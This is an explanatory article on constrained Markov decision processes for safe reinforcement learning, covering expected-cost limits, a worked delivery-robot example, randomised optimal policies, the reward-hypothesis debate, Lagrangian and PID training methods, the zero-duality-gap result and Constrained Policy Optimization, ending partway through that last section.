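# Constrained Markov decision processes: expected-cost limits, how they are set, and where they fail for safety-critical control

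## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world, maximising one quantity, the reward, while keeping one or more others, the costs, within limits. In safety work, a cost usually counts unwanted events such as collisions. The limit applies to the expected cost, meaning the average over everything that could happen. Operations researchers developed the model decades ago for problems such as queues and communication networks. It has since become the usual way to put safety requirements into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error.

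### States, actions and policies

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with a constraint added. An MDP has states, which describe the system's situation, and actions, which the agent (the robot, controller or program making the decisions) chooses between. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration, each classed as low, medium or high. One action is a high flow of coolant. When temperature and concentration are both medium, this action might lower the temperature with probability 90%, while a disturbance leaves the state unchanged with probability 10%. These are transition probabilities, and a full model specifies them for every pair of state and action. "Markov" means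 that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A modeller can meet this assumption by including in the state anything from the past that still matters.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each available action a probability in each state. The policy is deterministic if, in each state, one action has probability 1; otherwise the agent chooses at random in at least some states. Unlike a list of moves fixed in advance, a policy still supplies an action for the state the system is in after an unexpected disturbance.

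At each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and it aims for a large total over time. Many problems come in episodes, which are runs of the system from a starting state to an end, such as a delivery trip or one batch in the reactor. The total is then the sum of the rewards in the episode. For a system that never stops, this sum could grow without bound, so theorists multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

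Even under a fixed policy the total varies from one episode to the next, because the starting state, the agent's dice and the transitions all vary. Comparing policies takes a single number, and the standard choice is the expectation:

J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E means the average over all the episodes that π could produce, each weighted by its probability. Solving an ordinary MDP means finding the policy with the largest J_r(π). A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate this policy. Reinforcement learning is for the harder case where the agent has to find a good policy from experience.

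### The cost and the limit

A CMDP adds a cost at every step, alongside the reward, and a limit d. The expected cost has the same form as the expected reward:

J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ]

The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, which has several cost functions, each with its own limit. A feasible policy must meet all of them. Some papers call the limit a "threshold" or "budget", and some write it as b or ξ instead of d.

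Papers also differ on whether to discount costs, which changes what the limit d means. Achiam and colleagues discount them. In their experiments, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a plain sum over a finite episode, with a cost of 1 at each step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The limit d is then a number of unsafe steps per episode, which is easy to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the total, so late collisions count less than early ones, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

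The objective and the constraint are both expectations, so the constraint limits a policy's average cost over episodes. It does not limit the total cost of any single episode, called its realised cost. A feasible policy can produce episodes whose realised cost is well above the limit d, provided that enough others fall below it.

Some safety constraints are stricter than a limit on expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven common formulations. It describes the limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular and attributes its popularity to how easily the cost combines with the reward. If both have the same discount factor, the expected total of r + λc is exactly J_r(π) + λJ_c(π) for any number λ. An algorithm can therefore add the weighted cost to the reward and use methods for ordinary MDPs. This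 is mathematically convenient even when an average summarises the cost badly.

### Why not a penalty in the reward?

A constrained MDP gives violations a separate cost with its own limit, so the designer does not have to decide, for example, how many deliveries make up for one collision. The designer would have to make that decision if they instead subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every violation and solved an ordinary MDP.

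OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be the best policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

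Ray and colleagues make two objections to fixed penalties. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent within its requirements during training, even when the final policy is safe. The second objection is weaker than it seems because, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to satisfy the constraint during training either, so this depends on the algorithm.

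The first objection has quantitative support, though from outside reinforcement learning. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes training a neural network under a requirement that at least half its parameters be zero. A systematic search for a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. A penalty coefficient is hard to choose because it has no meaning on its own. A limit is in the same units as the quantity it restricts, and it is easier to carry over to a new task.

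Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability, which is probably the more important argument for safety work. A given policy either meets a limit such as "at most one collision per hundred trips" or doesn't, so other people can check it, and anyone who relaxes the limit has visibly changed the specification. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They think a penalty may work better for a quantity that is a soft preference or one objective among several.

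Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything meant by goals and purposes. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that CMDPs, which separate cost from reward, directly contradict a narrow reading of this hypothesis, on which one reward function is enough for any problem. In his view, the problems people want to solve are, more often than not, easiest to specify with several objectives. He gives the examples of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

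A sceptic can reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues answer that people can train cost functions from human feedback, as they do reward functions, and conjecture that cost functions will transfer between tasks more easily. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, while "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture seems right for blunt prohibitions like this one, but less obviously right for costs that depend on the details of a task. A designer who no longer has to set a penalty for a collision must still decide how many collisions are acceptable. Ray and colleagues describe this limit as a human-selected hyperparameter, meaning a setting that a person fixes by hand.

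### History

Constraints entered the theory of MDPs through operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations and systems efficiently. Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook on Markov decision processes has a chapter on them. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) then gave an algorithm for minimising a system's long-run average cost under linear conditions on how often the system is in each state and takes each action. Earlier solutions had worked only for systems in which every deterministic policy leads to at most one recurring group of states.

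Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* collected the theory, and papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it as the basic reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. One chapter covers the control of a single-server queue.

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues noted that linear programming could find optimal policies for finite CMDPs with known transition probabilities, but that methods were lacking for the high-dimensional control problems neural networks had begun to handle, such as making a simulated robot walk. Earlier attempts included a heuristic method from 2007 and a risk-constrained one from 2015. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, was the first general-purpose one to train neural-network policies with a guarantee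 that each update would nearly satisfy the cost limit.

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a shared set of tests in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box across a cluttered floor. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a safe path. The robot incurs cost for unsafe behaviour, such as when it enters a hazardous area or touches a fragile vase. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are acceptable in constrained reinforcement learning. They let users choose the cost limit, and 25 units per episode later became customary.

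Safety Gym relied on a software package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software and added two robots, speed limits, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and tasks for several agents at once. They also compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Safety-Gymnasium is now the most used set of tasks in the field.

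### A delivery robot

A problem with a single decision can illustrate much of what an expected-cost limit does. A delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly, and each trip is an episode. At the start of each trip, it chooses between two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and leads to a collision with probability 0.02. The long route earns a reward of 6 and never leads to a collision. A collision has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The operator sets the limit at d = 0.01 expected collisions per trip, or one per hundred trips on average.

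No discounting is needed, and the operator has not had to say how much reward would make up for a collision. A policy may be random, so one number describes the robot's whole policy, the probability p that it takes the short route. Solving the CMDP means finding the value of p that maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected number of collisions at or below 0.01.

### Costs that are averages and costs that record accidents

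The figure of 0.01 collisions per trip describes only the average over many trips, since any single trip either has a collision or does not. Whether using an average is a defect depends on what the cost measures.

Suppose the operator instead limits battery use to an average of 40 watt-hours per trip. A trip that uses 45 and a trip that uses 35 use the same total electricity as two trips at 40, so the overshoot on one cancels against the saving on the other. Wheel wear averages out in much the same way, and so does delay if the operator cares about typical service. Most early applications were of this sort. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes networks in which each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay, throughput and the probability of loss. Losing one packet among many thousands is seldom a disaster, so a bound on the loss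 rate covers most of what a user wants to know.

Collisions do not cancel out in this way, because if the robot hits someone on one trip, ninety-nine safe trips do not reduce the harm to that person. The expected cost here is the probability of an accident, so setting a limit on it means deciding how often the operator will accept one.

A limit on average cost makes sense when a good episode can make up for a bad one. Whether it can depends on the reason for the limit, even for the same quantity. Limiting average battery use is a sensible way to control an electricity bill, but a robot whose battery runs out in the middle of a road has had an accident, however little it used on other days.

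The CMDP itself does not distinguish between these kinds of cost, since it treats every cost as a number. Bloor and colleagues, writing for engineers who run chemical plants, say that constraints in expectation suit the learning algorithms well but are "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write that most methods use them anyway, and that a policy can meet such a limit and still be unsafe in its worst episodes. Whether an expected-cost limit is enough for a safety-critical system depends largely on which kind of cost the designer limits.

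## What the optimal policy looks like when the system is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy of a CMDP exactly, without learning. For the delivery robot, the best policy is to toss a coin before every trip to choose between the short route and the long one. Much larger problems can also have optimal policies that choose at random. The reason is easiest to see if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state.

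### Occupancy measures and the linear program

For a policy π, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the system is in state s and the agent takes action a, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(state s and action a at step t)

These numbers together make up the policy's occupancy measure. Every visit to a state-action pair brings the reward r(s, a) and the cost c(s, a), so the expected totals are visits multiplied by amounts, added up over all pairs:

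J_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

J_c(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

Both totals are linear in x but not in the policy's probabilities, because changing the action in an early state also changes how often the system reaches later states.

Only some collections of numbers are occupancy measures, because visits have to balance. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, then every state must satisfy

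Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts episodes that start there plus arrivals from elsewhere, discounted by one step. Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that any nonnegative numbers that satisfy this equation are the visit counts of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total number of visits to s.

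The same argument shows that memory does not help. For any policy that uses the past, there is one that uses only the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and expected cost. This equivalence holds only for expectations, since two policies with the same occupancy measure can distribute their costs across episodes quite differently.

The CMDP is now a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints: choose nonnegative x to maximise Σ x r, subject to the balance equations and Σ x c ≤ d. A system with 1,000 states, ten actions in each and a single limit gives 10,000 unknowns, 1,000 equations and one inequality. Standard solvers handle such programs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compares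 this with other kinds of constraint, such as a cap on the probability that an episode exceeds its budget. For those, finding a feasible policy is NP-hard even when the policy may randomise, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Expected-cost limits avoid this difficulty, which probably explains some of their popularity.

### The robot's best policy

The robot makes one decision per trip, so its occupancy measure has two entries: p for the short route and 1 − p for the long one. With rewards of 10 and 6, and a collision probability of 0.02 on the short route, the totals are

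J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_c = 0.02p

The return rises with p, so the robot should take the short route as often as the limit permits. With d = 0.01, the constraint 0.02p ≤ 0.01 gives p = 1/2. The robot takes the short route on half of all trips, earns 8 per trip on average, and has an expected cost of exactly 0.01.

The policy meets the operator's limit of 0.01 only on average across trips. The probability of a collision is 0.02 on the half of trips that take the short route and zero on the half that take the long route. All the collisions happen to people on the short route, and the long route's safety doesn't protect them; it only brings the average down to the limit. The policy is still feasible, and every other feasible policy earns less.

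The same calculation works for any limit between 0 and 0.02. The best p is d/0.02, and the best return is

6 + 4 × d/0.02 = 6 + 200d

The slope, 200, is the Lagrange multiplier λ of the constraint. It is the gain in the best return per unit of additional expected cost allowed. If the operator relaxes the limit from 0.010 to 0.011, allowing one more expected collision per thousand trips, the best return rises from 8 to 8.2. Moving a trip from the long route to the short one gains 4 in reward and adds 0.02 expected collisions, so the slope is 4/0.02 = 200. Above d = 0.02, the robot can always take the short route, so a looser limit gains nothing and the multiplier drops to zero. Setting d = 0.01 implies a tradeoff of 200 units of reward per expected collision, even though the operator never specified one.

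### Why optimal policies randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The balance equations define a solid with flat faces in the space of occupancy measures. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. A cost limit cuts through this solid and can create new corners partway along the old edges, where each point represents a mixture of the deterministic policies at the edge's two ends. For the robot, the solid is a line segment from "always long" to "always short", and the limit cuts it between its ends.

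In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), Feinberg and Shwartz prove that a feasible problem with M constraints has an optimal policy in which randomization adds at most M actions to the number a deterministic policy would use. A robot choosing a direction at each of a thousand junctions under a single collision limit therefore needs to choose randomly at no more than one of them.

That one coin toss can greatly increase the expected reward. Suppose the operator sets the limit at 0.0199, just below the risk of the short route. A robot that randomises takes the short route on 99.5% of trips and earns 9.98 on average, while a deterministic robot has to take the long route every time and earns 6. Szepesvári notes that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy can be as large as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

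The optimal policy also depends on where episodes start, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every state. Suppose the operator opens a second depot, from which the only route is safe, and a fraction β of trips still leave from the first. The expected cost is now 0.02βp, and the limit of 0.01 allows p = 0.5/β. If three quarters of trips leave from the first depot, the robot takes the short route on two thirds of them. If half do, it takes the short route on all of them. Nothing about the first depot has changed, but in this second case people on the short route are twice as likely as before to meet the robot on each trip from that depot, because deliveries from the other depot are safe. Szepesvári gives a similar two-state example, in which the optimal probability of a costly move depends on how many episodes begin in the state that allows it.

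If the second depot closes after deployment, the expected cost of a policy that was feasible for an even split between the depots doubles to 0.02. The policy then breaches the limit, even though the robot behaves exactly as before in every state.

### The difficulty of finding a deterministic policy

There are still good reasons to want a deterministic policy. Szepesvári observes that engineers find randomisation hard to sell in applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make the behaviour reproducible, but they do little for a person hit by a robot that chose the short route at random.

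Ruling out randomness makes an easy problem hard. The linear program no longer applies, because the designer must choose among the original corners of the solid and can't use the points between them. Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be hard. The problem is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

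Szepesvári gives a compact version of the construction. Make each of the N points a state, and each outgoing link an action that moves the system along it. Pay a reward of 1 whenever the system leaves a chosen starting point, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic policy always takes the same link out of a given point, so from the start it either never returns or returns every m steps for some fixed m. If it returns, its discounted total is

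1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m)

Two constraints, one from above and one from below, can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N). The only deterministic policies that satisfy both have m = N, meaning they visit all N points once before returning to the start. A fast method for deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. The argument does not apply to randomised policies, because they can reach the required total by mixing shorter and longer loops.

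With one constraint, a designer can find a feasible deterministic policy by ignoring the reward and minimising the cost, which is an ordinary MDP, and only finding the best feasible one is hard. McMahan points out that with two constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and McMahan also gives an approximation algorithm. For any fixed number of constraints, it finds in polynomial time a deterministic policy that earns at least as much reward as the true optimum and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen ε. An operator who cannot accept any excess can run the algorithm with limits of d − ε, if a feasible policy exists for those limits, and give up a little reward.

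Requiring the limit to hold from every state, and not just on average over starting states, adds a complication. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want this for systems such as autonomous vehicles. They also want a deterministic policy, so that people can explain what the vehicle did. They show that the obvious algorithm may never settle on a policy. In their example, the agent chooses between a hasty action and a careful one in a state it may return to, and the limit on the probability of failure is an unrealistically lax 0.85. An agent that is always careful fails with probability 0.59. Being hasty once and careful afterwards gives 0.82, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to the hasty action, which scores better. But an agent that is hasty on every visit fails with probability 0.89.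 This exceeds the limit, so the algorithm switches back to the careful action, which puts being hasty once within the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

### Why the right penalty does not give the right policy

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that a penalty based on the multiplier can replace the limit. Scalarization means merging several objectives into one number. For example, if the multiplier is 200 per collision, the designer would subtract 200 from the reward for each collision, drop the limit, and solve an ordinary MDP.

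With a penalty of λ per collision, the robot's short trip is worth 10 − 0.02λ on average and its long trip is worth 6. If λ is below 200, the robot always takes the short route and has twice the permitted number of collisions. If λ is above 200, it always takes the long route and earns 6 when it could have earned 8. At exactly 200, both routes are worth 6, so every value of p maximises the penalised reward, including the correct policy, p = 1/2, and the infeasible policy "always short". An MDP solver that returns a deterministic policy will return one of the two wrong policies, "always short" or "always long".

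The collision rate jumps from 0.02 to 0 as λ passes 200, so no penalty, however finely tuned, produces a rate near 0.01 except by luck in breaking the tie at 200. In larger problems the jumps are often smaller because many deterministic policies have intermediate costs, and a careful search over penalties may land close enough to the limit for practical purposes.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, including "always rock". Only the even mixture is safe if the opponent is free to change. In the CMDP, the multiplier plays the opponent. The quantity that both sides contest is the Lagrangian, J_r − λ(J_c − d), which for the robot is

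6 + 4p − λ(0.02p − 0.01)

At p = 1/2 the bracket is zero, so the total is 8 for every λ. At p = 1 the total is also 8 when λ = 200, but it falls if λ rises. Solving the constrained problem means finding the policy whose total doesn't fall when λ rises, and fixing λ in advance rules out checking this. Algorithms that keep adjusting λ during training bring the check back, but they have difficulties of their own.

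In an example from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. From the middle it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Replacing the requirements with weights gives the agent 1 for each step in the middle and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in the corresponding region. If both λ₁ and λ₂ are below 1, the agent returns to the middle every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If either is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

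Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the constrained and penalised problems have the same optimal value once λ is right, but solving the penalised problem does not necessarily give the optimal policy for the constrained one. For the robot, the Lagrangian and the constrained return are both 8. Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in a convex problem, the constrained optimum is among the solutions of the correctly penalised problem, and is sure to be the only solution if the objective is strictly convex. A linear program is convex but not strictly convex, so it lacks this guarantee.

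They show that outside convex problems, the constrained optimum may not be among the penalised solutions. This can happen when a designer allows only deterministic policies. Suppose the robot has a third route, with a reward of 7 and a collision probability of 0.01. At d = 0.01 this is the best deterministic choice, since the short route breaks the limit and the long one earns only 6. But no penalty selects it, because the short route beats it for every penalty below 300 and the long route beats it for every penalty above 100.

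### Is one reward function always enough?

The robot's problem looks like a counterexample to Sutton's reward hypothesis, read narrowly as the claim that one reward function is always enough. Every MDP with a single reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but the robot's only optimal policy is random, so no reward function on the same states and actions can have the coin toss as its only solution. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same argument about animals, using the example of a forager that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget.

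The qualification "on the same states and actions" matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the goal is to follow one particular deterministic policy, a reward of +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other will always work. This doesn't cover the coin toss, which is random. But if the robot's state includes the route it took last time, "take the other one" is a deterministic policy with the same average reward and cost as the coin toss, and the designer can reward the robot for alternating. This is of little help in practice, since the designer must have solved the problem before writing the reward.

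Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do something similar without knowing the answer first. They add to the state a running total of how far the agent is over or under its allowance. Their reward is the original one minus any increase in a penalty, which is zero while the agent is under its allowance and grows as it goes further over. For the delivery robot, a short trip would add 0.01 to the total and a long trip would subtract 0.01, so with a steep enough penalty the robot would take short trips while under its allowance and long ones while over it. The reward function on the enlarged state never changes. Over T steps, the total violation and the total reward lost relative to the best policy both grow roughly as √T, with high probability, so both shrink towards zero per step. A single reward can therefore nearly replace a constraint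 if it can depend on the past.

In their best reply, defenders of the reward hypothesis question whether a constrained objective is a coherent goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. It proves that a single reward, depending only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how preferences carry over time. The paper also shows that constrained objectives can violate two of the classic axioms.

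One of these is independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when a coin toss might replace either option with the same third option C. The operator's preferences in the delivery robot example violate it. Let A be the optimal half-and-half policy and B be "always short". The operator prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether C, "always long", replaces each policy. A then takes the short route on a quarter of trips and earns 7. B takes it on half of trips, meets the limit and earns 8, so the operator now prefers B.

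The other is continuity. The operator prefers the half-and-half policy to "always long", and "always long" to "always short". Continuity then requires some mixture of the half-and-half policy and "always short" to be exactly as good as "always long". No such mixture exists, because the half-and-half policy is better than "always long" on its own, but adding any share of "always short", however small, pushes it over the limit and makes it worse.

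On this view, Szepesvári's examples don't refute the hypothesis because they fall outside its definition of "goals and purposes". The defence therefore rests partly on that definition, and Bowling and colleagues present their result as neither a proof nor a refutation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the definition has to exclude goals whose parts can't be measured on a common scale. An operator who refuses to say how many deliveries are worth a collision may have such a goal.

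Still, the violation of independence suggests that average limits are an odd way to handle accidents. Whether the operator accepts the short route on one trip depends on what happens on other trips, which makes sense for a battery budget but less sense for a person the robot might hit. Someone who cared only about deliveries and collisions, and traded them off at a fixed rate, would have no need to toss a coin and could take the short route every time or never. The half-and-half policy is optimal only because of the limit. But limits often come from a regulator or an insurer, and an operator who has to meet one cannot replace it with a penalty just because the regulator's preferences violate independence.

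## Training policies under an expected-cost limit, and what the guarantees cover

Linear programming finds the best policy only if the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list every state. Neither condition holds for a robot that steers by camera. Its policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates J_r and J_c from the results, changes the parameters a little, and repeats.

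A guarantee for such an algorithm can cover the final policy, the average of all the policies it ran during training, or every one of them. If training takes place in a simulator, only the final policy matters, but on a real robot, every policy the algorithm tries can injure someone.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common approach charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes the policy so as to increase J_r − λJ_c, using any method for ordinary MDPs. It then updates the price:

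λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

The constant K sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit, falls while the cost is below it, and never becomes negative. This is called a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and λ as the dual variable.

For the delivery robot, the correct penalty λ is 200 per collision, and the correct policy takes the short route with probability p = 1/2. Suppose training starts at p = 1/2 with λ too low, at 150, and the algorithm updates both in small steps. At this penalty the short route is still the better choice, so p climbs, the expected cost passes the limit and λ starts to rise. When λ reaches its correct value of 200, p is at its highest and the policy is at its most dangerous. The expected cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising while p comes down. By the time p is back at 1/2,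 λ has overshot to about 250, and the robot becomes too cautious. With very small steps, p and λ circle the solution forever, and with larger steps the circles grow.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, with λ lagging the cost by about a quarter of a cycle. Because λ is a running total of past violations, its update is a form of integral control, which responds late because it acts on accumulated error.

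Their remedy comes from the same field. A PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D × rise in J_c since the last update)

I is the running total of violations, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. In the robot's case, the proportional term raises the multiplier above 200 while p is still at its peak, so the policy turns back sooner and the swings die out. This term is zero when the cost equals the limit, so it doesn't change the solution. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit, and does nothing when the cost falls.

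In one of the harder tasks, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried. A fast enough integral term could also remove them, but the multiplier λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. These results are experimental, and Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work. Their method also still needs tuning. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the correct λ grows tenfold, and controller constants that worked before may adjust it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's.

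Researchers are still working on this delay. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction to the policy update only while the cost is above the limit. The correction is gentle where a small change in the parameters changes the cost a lot, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where the cost barely responds. It doesn't change which policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum of the constrained problem. In the paper's navigation and locomotion tests, policies still exceeded the limit but returned to it faster than under competing methods.

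### Zero duality gap

The Lagrangian method searches over prices, and it is not obvious that any price leads to the right answer. For each λ, define

D(λ) = the largest value of J_r − λ(J_c − d) over all policies

D(λ) is never below the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has J_c − d ≤ 0 and the second term can only add to its score. The lowest value of D over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore also an upper bound on the best feasible return. The difference between the two is the duality gap.

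For the robot, "always short" is the best response when λ is below 200 and gives D(λ) = 10 − 0.01λ. Above 200, "always long" is best and gives D(λ) = 6 + 0.01λ. The minimum is D(200) = 8, which the half-and-half policy also earns, so the gap is zero. If the operator forbids random choices, D stays the same but the best feasible policy earns only 6, so the gap is 2.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, including those with continuous states and actions. This holds even though J_r and J_c are not convex or concave functions of the policy, and duality gaps are common in such problems. The proof uses occupancy measures. Any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the best return is a concave function of the limit, and this concavity is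 enough to make the gap zero.

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that the agent may use any policy, including random ones, and that the problem is strictly feasible. Strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition, means that some policy has an expected cost below the limit by a margin ξ > 0. That policy puts a cap on the correct price:

λ ≤ (best feasible return − return of the strictly feasible policy) / ξ

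"Always long" has a return of 6 and a margin of 0.01, so the cap is (8 − 6)/0.01 = 200, which here equals the correct λ. If the margin were a tenth as large and the returns were the same, the cap would be 2,000. Training algorithms often search for λ only up to such a cap, and their guarantees weaken as the margin shrinks. When costs are nonnegative and the limit is zero, there is no margin.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the gap for networks that can approximate any policy closely. Suppose the network can match every policy's action probabilities in each state with a total error of at most e. If rewards and costs per step are at most 1, the gap is at most

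(1 + λ) e / (1 − γ)

where λ is the multiplier for a slightly tightened limit. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this comes to 11, when the most that any policy can earn is 100. Better networks reduce e. But as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, the networks in common use generally can't approximate every policy, because they output only the mean of a bell curve over actions, and sometimes its variance. A network of this kind cannot toss a coin between steering left and steering right of an obstacle, since the curve's peak lies between the two.

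A third theorem, on training, assumes that for every value of λ the learning algorithm finds a policy whose penalised return is close to the best possible. Updating λ after each solution then brings D(λ) close to the optimal return in a bounded number of updates. In a simulated grid with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one, Paternain and colleagues found that the gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each value of λ. It shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per value, which is closer to what practitioners do.

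None of this guarantees that the policies produced during training meet the cost limit. Even with the correct Lagrange multiplier, "always short" scores as well as the coin toss, although it exceeds the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit. The obstacle is that an algorithm doesn't know a new policy's cost until it has run it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts the cost from episodes of the current policy, π_k:

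J_c(π) ≈ J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The states s come from those that π_k visits, and the actions a come from the new policy π. A_c(s, a) is the cost advantage, which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following π_k, compared with following π_k throughout. This prediction is called a surrogate, and CPO uses a similar one for the reward. Both are inaccurate to the extent that π visits different states from π_k.

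To keep the error small, CPO considers only policies close to the current one, which make up the trust region. A policy is in this region if the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between it and the current policy is at most δ on average over the states visited. Each update picks the policy in the trust region with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d.

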